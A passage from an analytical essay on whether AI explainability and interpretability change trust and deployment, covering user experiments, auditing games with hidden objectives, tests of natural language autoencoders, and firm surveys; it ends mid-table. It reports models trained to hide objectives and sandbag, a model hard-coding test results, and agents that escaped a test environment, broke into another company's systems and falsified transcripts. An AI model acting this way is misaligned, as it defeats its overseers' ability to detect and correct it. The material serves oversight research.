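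Pooled results suggest that explainability has a real but fairly small effect on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20, which would mean that explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Not all the studies were randomized trials, so some of the correlation may reflect other qualities of the systems that people found easy to understand. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, found that explanations often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone.

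*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that discusses its explanations with the user. People who trusted the system more agreed with it more often and were less likely to keep their own correct judgment when the system was wrong.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. The best account of when they do is that people check an AI's answer if checking takes little effort compared with solving the problem themselves, and if the explanation makes a mistake visible.

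*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the right exit with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and some saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a line is much less work than searching for a way out. Written directions helped less because participants had to match them to the maze. In easy mazes the explanation helped little, because people could find the exit about as quickly as they could check the route.

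Logic questions can work the same way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its reasoning got 72.5%, more than the model alone or a group that saw explanations by human experts. A careful reader can catch a bad inference in such a question without special knowledge, because the passage and the argument are both on the page. Readers still failed to correct over half of the model's errors.

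The table compares three of these experiments. The first figure in each cell is for people who saw only the answer, and the second is for people who also had the aid.

| Experiment | Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Supporting paragraph | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |
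| Palod and colleagues | One-sided argument | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments on both sides | 60.4% → 67.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Model's reasoning | 62.5% → 89.2% | 72.5% → 52.5% |

The aids that cut errors gave people something to test the answer against, such as an outside source, a counterargument or reasoning they could follow. Kim and colleagues saw this within a single kind of explanation, a supporting paragraph. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the paragraph was consistent, but 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself, for instance by calling a claim true and then giving population figures that ruled it out.

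Easy checks help only if people make them, and 189 of the 308 participants in Kim's experiment never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Most interpretability findings are hard to check. A loan officer can compare a stated reason with the applicant's file, but that won't show whether the model used that reason. If a developer reports that its tools found no sign of deception inside a model, a buyer without access to the model can't check the report at all. An auditor who can rerun the analysis is better able to check it, like the person tracing a route through the maze.

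### Willingness to adopt a system

Choosing to use an AI is closer to a gatekeeper's decision than relying on its answers is. Explanations also have a clearer positive effect on that choice, mostly because they make people feel that they understand the AI.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand the way a human doctor reaches a diagnosis. They understand the doctor hardly better than the algorithm. Brief explanations of how each one works increased people's sense of understanding more for the algorithm than for the doctor, and made them more willing to use the algorithm. This fits the first step of the claim, that opacity makes people hesitate.

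*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found a similar route to trust. Participants looked at charts from standard explanation methods, with or without a written explanation by a language model. The text raised trust, and how well people thought they understood statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise (0.239 out of 0.255 on the scale used). The text was assigned at random, but the feeling of understanding was only measured, so it may not have caused the trust. If it did, a gatekeeper could come to trust a system because of the same feeling that misled Charbel-Raphaël after his five hours of study.

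Explanations may also make people more likely to keep using a system after it fails. In the game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants decided each day how many cups of a drink to make, with real money at stake, and could take advice from an algorithm. The advice was perfect for several days and then went wrong. Use of the adviser dropped less among people who had received detailed explanations, and people were willing to pay more for AI advice that came with an explanation. This supports the commercial bet in Amodei's essay, at least for small sums in a game. Whether it was sensible to keep using the adviser depends on whether the failure was a fluke.

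The effect of an explanation also depends on the kind of decision. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* (2025) reports that people avoided algorithms more when the decision was about a person than when it was about an object. Explaining the algorithm removed nearly all of that difference and had no effect on decisions about objects. Mortgage assessment is a decision about people, so explanations may reassure a bank's staff more there than in property valuation.

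Explanations also affect the people an algorithm makes decisions about. *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies) describes an experiment with 1,107 workers at a Chinese food delivery platform, who accepted an algorithm's decisions more readily when they were told what they could change to get a better result. The workers had no power to refuse the system, but their acceptance could still speed its spread by reducing complaints.

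Some kinds of transparency reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less. From such a disclosure, others learn that AI was involved but not how it works, so they have a reason to be suspicious and no way to resolve it. Knowledge of AI can also make people more cautious. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Explaining honestly how a system works might therefore slow adoption among these people.

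### Trust without an explanation

Knowledge at Wharton describes two experiments in which making an AI interpretable had no significant effect on people's trust in it, while telling them afterward whether its predictions had come true had a larger effect. The participants, 800 in one experiment and 711 in the other, predicted whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved toward the AI's prediction. Neither intervention improved participants' performance much. Some participants abandoned the AI after one failure, and others changed their predictions more than its advice justified.

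Many important uses of AI lack the quick feedback of speed dating. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A developer that releases a model with a rare but catastrophic flaw may see only good results until the flaw causes a disaster. Explanations probably have more influence in such cases because people have little other evidence by which to judge the system, but the Wharton experiments did not test that.

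Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues more generally that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For Shen, trusting a tool means expecting it to do some specific thing, such as diagnosing new patients accurately or treating two groups alike. Deciding whether to trust it therefore means predicting its behavior, and anyone who can run the system freely on inputs they choose can gather evidence for that prediction. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines that they could not explain, and patients gradually stop checking their pulse after getting a pacemaker. A description of how a model works is useful only to the extent that it helps someone predict what the model will do. Shen also warns that people need some reason to trust the explanation itself.

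The argument is persuasive for machines that do one job many times under steady conditions. It is weaker when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and those trials must resemble real use. They also cover only the situations the tester thinks to try, which is why testing with paired applications did not detect the mortgage model's bias. Shen grants that interpretability can reduce the data needed and can help when people cannot specify in advance everything they want from a system.

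Few gatekeepers can run a system whenever they want, though, and Shen's argument gives them good reason to demand more access before they accept an explanation instead.

### Trials in working organizations

Field trials test explanations on people doing real work. In one, described in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health competition. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third also saw the AI's reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the screeners were experts and the AI was GPT-4.

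Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding explanations increased compliance but did not produce better decisions than recommendations alone. Explanations had the most effect where there was no clear right answer. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), reported that they raised adherence by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea, but made no significant difference on objective ones. In the 2025 version, both AI groups outperformed people working alone. In a later version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without explanations improved decisions.

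In this trial, following the advice more often led people to reject more entries. If an AI system that screens vendors or reviews models tends to find fault, persuasive explanations will lead its users to reject more of them. Explanations make people more likely to follow whatever advice they accompany, so they speed deployment only when the advice is to go ahead.

A field experiment at a large fashion company found that interpretability can instead reduce compliance. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied employees who decided how many products to send to each store (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Some had help from a model they could interpret, and others from one they could not. When demand was hard to predict, employees followed the opaque model more and made better decisions with it. Interviews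 suggested that employees wrongly overruled the simpler model because they could see how it worked and thought they could spot its mistakes, and that they trusted the opaque model because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

Overconfidence was also the problem here, but it made people trust the system too little. The trial also shows that a company can get a black box widely used through colleagues' endorsements, without any explanation.

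*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that explanations such as SHAP attributions can also make people more confident in the options that fit what they already believed, even when the confidence is unwarranted. It describes a trial in a European public employment agency, where counselors at six job centers saw an algorithm's estimate of each job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Counselors at three of the centers also saw SHAP attributions for the estimate. With only three centers in each group, local differences could have produced much of the result. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means the same explanation could push two gatekeepers with different beliefs in opposite directions.

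In an experiment by Alex Chan, discussed by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people acting as loan officers avoided explanations of an AI's advice when their financial incentives conflicted with fairness. A bank could therefore buy an explainable system and tell its banking supervisor that explanations are available, even if its staff have reasons not to open them.

### From quiz players to regulators

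These experiments are informative about loan officers, doctors and anyone else who handles an AI's output case by case. Applying them to a regulator, a procurement team or a release committee requires several further assumptions. A procurement team has months to decide, can hire specialists and demand a trial, and its members may lose their jobs over a bad purchase, whereas a quiz player has about a minute and risks a few cents. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of helping people judge an AI's claims about scientific articles. It cautions that its sample came from the general public, and that professionals who care about the quality of the data might accept a language model's explanations less readily.

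Expertise and high stakes don't guarantee better judgment, though, as the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment show. Institutional gatekeepers also face a pressure that most experiments leave out, because the company that supplies the explanation wants approval and can choose which findings to present. Participants in Kim's experiment saw as many explanations for wrong answers as for right ones, but a vendor doesn't have to explain its failures as clearly as its successes.

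Gatekeepers may also care more about other things than about explanations. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Information about jobs lost to AI cut the managers' intended adoption by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video. The experiment did not include explanations of how AI works, so it can't show which matters more. But it does show that real managers' intentions can change substantially for reasons unrelated to a system's reliability, though intentions stated in a survey may not lead to purchases.

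We can't use any of these effects as the rise in deployment in the break-even formula. If users accept 11 percentage points more of an AI's right answers, companies won't necessarily deploy 11% more AI. They might deploy no more if the decision depends on price, or far more if a doubtful committee was holding up the project.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could give real procurement teams files on two versions of a lending model, one sound and one with a hidden bias, and add white-box findings to half of the files. They would record whether each team approved the model, how long the decision took, and what further tests the team demanded. If the findings made teams approve both versions sooner, that would be strong evidence that interpretability can give false reassurance. If the findings sped up approval of the sound model and delayed approval of the biased one, the teams would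 be using interpretability as its supporters hope.

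## Technical tests of what interpretability tools find

White-box findings should change a procurement team's mind only if the tools behind them catch real faults that cheaper tests would miss. Researchers can't measure this on an ordinary model because they don't have a complete list of its faults, so they plant a fault in a model, keep it secret, and see whether investigators can find it.

### The auditing game

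In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind, the one Amodei mentions in his essay. It went as follows:

1. A "red team" gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers train chat models partly by having a second model, the reward model, score their answers, and reward models tend to favor some things for no good reason. The red team taught its model to exploit those biases.
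2. The red team also trained the model not to reveal this objective.
3. Four "blue teams", which did not know the objective, investigated the model. Their methods included behavioral tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data.
4. A team won if it identified the objective. Spotting odd behavior was not enough.

The last step is hard because one objective can cause many unrelated habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reused the game, the model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions.

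Three of the four teams won. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the winners relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. Anthropic has since explained that the interpretability tools that helped in this game led the auditor back to the data from which the model had learned its habits. The game shows that a well-equipped team can uncover a hidden objective, but it can't show how much interpretability helped. Most outside evaluators have only the black-box access that Brundage and colleagues describe, so they are far less well equipped.

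Another game gives more reason to want access to models' internals. Taylor and colleagues (2025) had teams look for models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Four teams are a very small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and ran it over 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers do. Some versions learned the behavior from example conversations and others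 from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
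| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioral audit | No | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write a user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives it raw text to continue | No | 58.0% |

White-box tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the raw-text method reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models.

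A tool can mislead the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other runs, the agent had a good clue but missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current model might make better use of the same clues.

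Interpretability did make a large difference in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With each of two black-box tools, it found this in 15 runs. A buyer that cut back on black-box testing to pay for white-box testing could therefore catch fewer faults, which would make *d* in the break-even formula negative.

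These rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. Training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of it, so planted faults may be unusually easy to find, though they can also be unusually hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 models from an earlier set of tests because planting the fault had damaged their general abilities. The logit lens, a simple interpretability tool that translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict at that point, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Poorly made test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

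### Turning activations into text

The most promising newer tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two extra copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training pushes the two copies to make this error as small as possible:

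error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, V(h) is its description and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from that description. The hope is that a description good enough to rebuild an activation will also show a reader what the model was "thinking".

Anthropic tried the method on the auditing game. The auditor, this time an AI agent, did not have the data that had taught the model its objective. It found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that reading a model's internals can reveal something that other methods miss. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model that was certain to have a fault. Anthropic describes the game as a toy version of the real problem, though it already uses the method in audits before releasing models.

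The descriptions contain errors. In one example, the tool's description referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anyone with the transcript can catch that mistake, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. The tool also writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, so running it on every part of a long transcript takes too much computation.

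Better training may not fix the errors, because the training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately and does not directly reward describing it truthfully. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a license plate identifies a car without describing its engine. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev that fits this argument. Descriptions from a similar tool identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

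Some errors are fixable. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the text that produced an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it, so people can inspect the reconstruction. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method. It helps show what the model had read, which is the easier thing to check.

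*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested the tool on tasks closer to auditing, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model couldn't otherwise report. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better just by reading the text than Qwen3-8B did with either the text or the descriptions. An auditor with a strong enough model may not need to examine internals for this kind of question.

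Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the tool could show why a model had made a mistake. Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked the right option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the auditor had to say whether the symbol had caused the error. Scores stopped improving early in training, and redesigning the tool didn't help. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues, whom they cite, found that several white-box methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. This limitation is serious for a gatekeeper, because approving a model means predicting how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

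Longer training made the tool better at rebuilding activations but worse at some tasks, so a developer that picked the version with the best reconstruction score could end up with a weaker auditor. Rewarding true statements reduced the errors, but only when the researchers did it briefly at the end of training. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and noncommittal.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

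Before these text-based tools, the field had high hopes for sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of the year, the team worked on rebuilding activations more accurately, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from it. The team then tested the autoencoders on practical tasks with measurable results. As in the mortgage study, they did worse than simpler methods, here probes and steering, when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. But they were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

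One problem is that autoencoders leave out much of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much is lost by replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's version. The model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought few people outside the field realized this, because most papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. A hidden fault could easily be in the part the autoencoder fails to capture.

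Some methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, and several popular methods for highlighting important pixels still produced much the same pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights scored about as well on automated ratings of interpretability as features from trained ones. Developers can also rig an explanation, as in the experiment that Sengupta and colleagues describe. The ease of understanding an explanation therefore tells a gatekeeper very little about whether it is true.

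Nanda's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025. It gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. It advises starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those have failed. The team also admits that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", a passage Henry (2026) quotes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The team still works with models' internals. In Nanda's favorite example, a model behaved well because it recognized a safety test. Researchers subtracted one simple difference in activations and could then test the model properly.

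In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field gave up too early and misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99–100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata says most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, auditors could study a model directly and avoid the losses that sparse autoencoders cause. But Henry notes that the figures come from preliminary audits and that Goodfire has not begun full audits of the largest models.

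### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda used to believe that interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against a deceptive AI. The usual argument is that a deceptive model can produce the answers its examiners want, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. In 2025 he argued that people who reason this way hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioral testing. Interpretability tools can also be wrong, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or even 99.9% of a model would be enough to rule out deception.

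One reply is that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda doubted that anyone would understand that much. He also worried about what might emerge from a great many small mechanisms that each make sense alone. The same worry applies to Cammarata's readable neurons.

He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little", as Henry (2026) quotes him in *Whatever the Odds*. He still wants developers to use it as one of several layers of defense, because even a weak test is useful if it catches faults the other layers miss.

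In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry recounts that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the evaluator METR examined. A record of the agents' activations would have been a valuable separate source of evidence because the agents could not have edited it in the same way, but nobody appears to have made one. Such a record would not be foolproof, since Bailey and colleagues showed that models can evade a probe completely under some conditions.

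Potts (2025) works on interpretability and calls it one of his favorite fields. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he looked for a case in which it had clearly made AI safer and found none he was happy with. He gave the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions, without any known help from interpretability. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to fail eventually.

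### Anthropic's change of priorities

By late 2026 Anthropic had become worried about that breakdown. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved toward work that should help with safety within 18 months.

The main reason for the hurry is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers who depend on reading what a model writes will therefore miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening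 inside them at the time.

Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, which is consistent with the invented details and missed objectives in the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

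Anthropic now relies more on interpretability, largely because the alternatives are getting worse rather than because it has met Amodei's 2027 goal. A gatekeeper who hears that a developer monitors its model's internals could easily take that to mean the problem has been solved.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a release committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and then an interpretability audit finds nothing. How much safer the committee should feel depends on how often the audit would have found a fault that was there. If p is the original chance of a fault, c is the share of faulty models that the audit catches and f is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, then:

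chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table assumes no false alarms, which flatters the audit.

| Share of faulty models caught | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The top row uses the best result for natural language autoencoders in the auditing game, and the second row uses the best black-box tool in AuditBench. The two tests differ too much to compare the tools fairly, but either rate would leave a committee with good reason to worry. If the audit in the top row also flagged 10% of sound models, a clean result would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%. An alarm would raise it to about 14%, so the committee would need to confirm the finding before acting on it. A single confirmed finding can be enough to stop a release.

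The same figures give a rough value for the break-even formula. An auditor whose success rate in the auditing game rises from under 3% to between 12% and 15% catches roughly a tenth to a seventh of the faults it would otherwise have missed. If real faults were like the planted one and developers repaired every fault they found, deployment could grow by only about 10% to 18% before total harm returned to its old level.

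A bank checking its mortgage model for racial bias is in a much better position than a laboratory looking for deception. The bank knows what it is looking for, so it can use the simple probes and steering that work best on known concepts. It can also plant different kinds of bias in copies of the model and count how many its tools detect. If they detect nearly all of them, finding no bias in the real model is good evidence that it has none, at least of those kinds. No laboratory has a comparable detection rate for deception that arises by accident in a frontier model. Until one does, a scan that finds no deception should do very little to bring a release forward.

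## Surveys of what holds firms and the public back

Even an unreliable interpretability scan can speed up a deployment if the people who must approve it were hesitating mainly because the system was opaque. Statistical offices, consultancies and regulators have asked firms what slows their use of AI. The answers depend heavily on which firms they survey and which reasons they list as options.

### Firms that considered AI and decided against it

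Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs an annual survey of companies and reports the results in *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026). The 2025 survey covered about 157,000 companies with at least ten employees. Among those that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70.3% said they lacked the relevant expertise, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026).

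The table gives the other reasons, and firms could choose more than one. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* reports the answers from large firms (250 or more employees) as shares of all large firms, including the many that already use AI. The table converts these into shares of the large firms that had considered AI and decided against it, so the figures in that column are approximate.

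| Reason for not using AI | All firms that considered it | Large firms that considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 65% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 51% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 59% |
| Cost | 38.4% | 35% |
| Lack of suitable data | – | 44% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | – | 38% |
| Ethical considerations | – | 21% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 17.8% | 10% |

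The eight reasons don't include being unable to understand or explain what the AI does. A firm with that worry might have chosen legal uncertainty, ethics or even lack of expertise, so the survey can't show how common the worry is. The survey also leaves out the financial sector, where Amodei expects explanations to matter most.

The percentages describe only a small part of European business. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that only 11.1% of firms had considered AI and not adopted it. Out of every 100 firms, about 20 were using AI and 69 had never considered it. Lack of expertise was therefore a stated obstacle for about 8 firms in 100.

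The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on how many new users explanations could bring in. Legal uncertainty held back about 6 firms in 100. If all of them had adopted AI as soon as the law became clear, the number of users per 100 firms would have risen from 20 to 26, or by about 30%. The real effect among firms that have considered AI and held back is probably much smaller, because explanations could remove only the legal doubt that comes from opacity, and many of these firms also lacked expertise.

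Eurostat's question about obstacles covers only firms that don't use AI, so its figures leave out any company that hesitated over an opaque model but bought it after seeing an explanation. Even if explanations were very good at removing hesitation, the firms they persuaded would not appear in these results.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of these firms that called AI useless fell from 20.7% to 17.8%, while the share worried about data protection rose from 48.8% to 52.7%. Firms may have become more worried about privacy, or the less worried firms may have adopted AI, leaving a higher share of worried firms among those remaining. Small changes are also weak evidence because the figures can move sharply. In Bulgaria, the share citing expertise rose from 61.6% to 72.7% in one year.

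### Firms that see no use for AI

The U.S. Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). In North Carolina, firms with no plans to adopt AI most often said that it was "not applicable" to their business. Their second most common reason was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

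A roofing company that sees no use for AI has no reason to worry about whether it could explain a model's decisions. Firms that cite a lack of knowledge don't know what AI could do for them, which is a different problem from opacity. A demonstration would help them more than a SHAP chart showing how each input affected a model's output.

Stated plans seem to be better evidence than stated reasons. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms in the Census survey expected with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were close, with just over 20% expecting to be using AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Reasons for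 refusing AI may be more accurate, though managers may be able to predict their own decisions without knowing what drives them.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on the survey's wording and sample. The European Central Bank surveyed about 6,000 firms in twelve euro area countries in 2025, and around 70% reported some use of AI, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Only 7% of respondents called their use significant. Eurostat put AI use at 20% for the same year. Given that gap of 50 percentage points between surveys, a difference of a few points between two reasons for not using AI means very little.

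### McKinsey's figures

Explainability looks much more important when a survey lists it as a possible answer. In a 2024 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents selected it as a key risk in adopting generative AI, and 17% said they were working to reduce that risk. So at least 23% of respondents saw the risk but were not working to reduce it.

The risk may not have been holding firms back. Or they may have wanted to act but lacked good tools, which is plausible because the standard attribution methods suit a credit score much better than a long written answer. The two figures don't show which explanation is right. A person can also call something a key risk and still approve the project, so the 40% doesn't measure how many firms delayed one.

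McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and its article discussing these figures, *Building AI trust*, is partly a sales pitch for explainability. The article tells companies to hire specialists, buy or build tools and set up a center of excellence. It promises lower risk, better models and earlier detection of bias, but also more adoption and higher revenue. It says the explainability team should be "builders, not judges" and focus on speeding up innovation.

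Developers find it useful to involve explanation specialists early. But a team that management has told not to judge can't easily stop a launch when it finds a fault. The article shows that consultants market explainability as a way to increase deployment, which is what the critics fear. It doesn't measure how much deployment increased.

McKinsey also asserts that customers and employees who don't trust an AI system won't use it. Regulators have asked British financial firms how well they understand the AI they already use, and the answers partly test that claim.

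### Financial firms that use AI they only partly understand

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Three-quarters of the firms were already using AI. Among firms using it or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, and 34% said they understood it completely. The gaps were mainly due to firms buying models from other companies.

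Unlike Eurostat, the regulators asked directly about explainability and asked how strong each constraint was. The table shows the three top-rated non-regulatory constraints and, for comparison, the top regulatory one, data protection rules.

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
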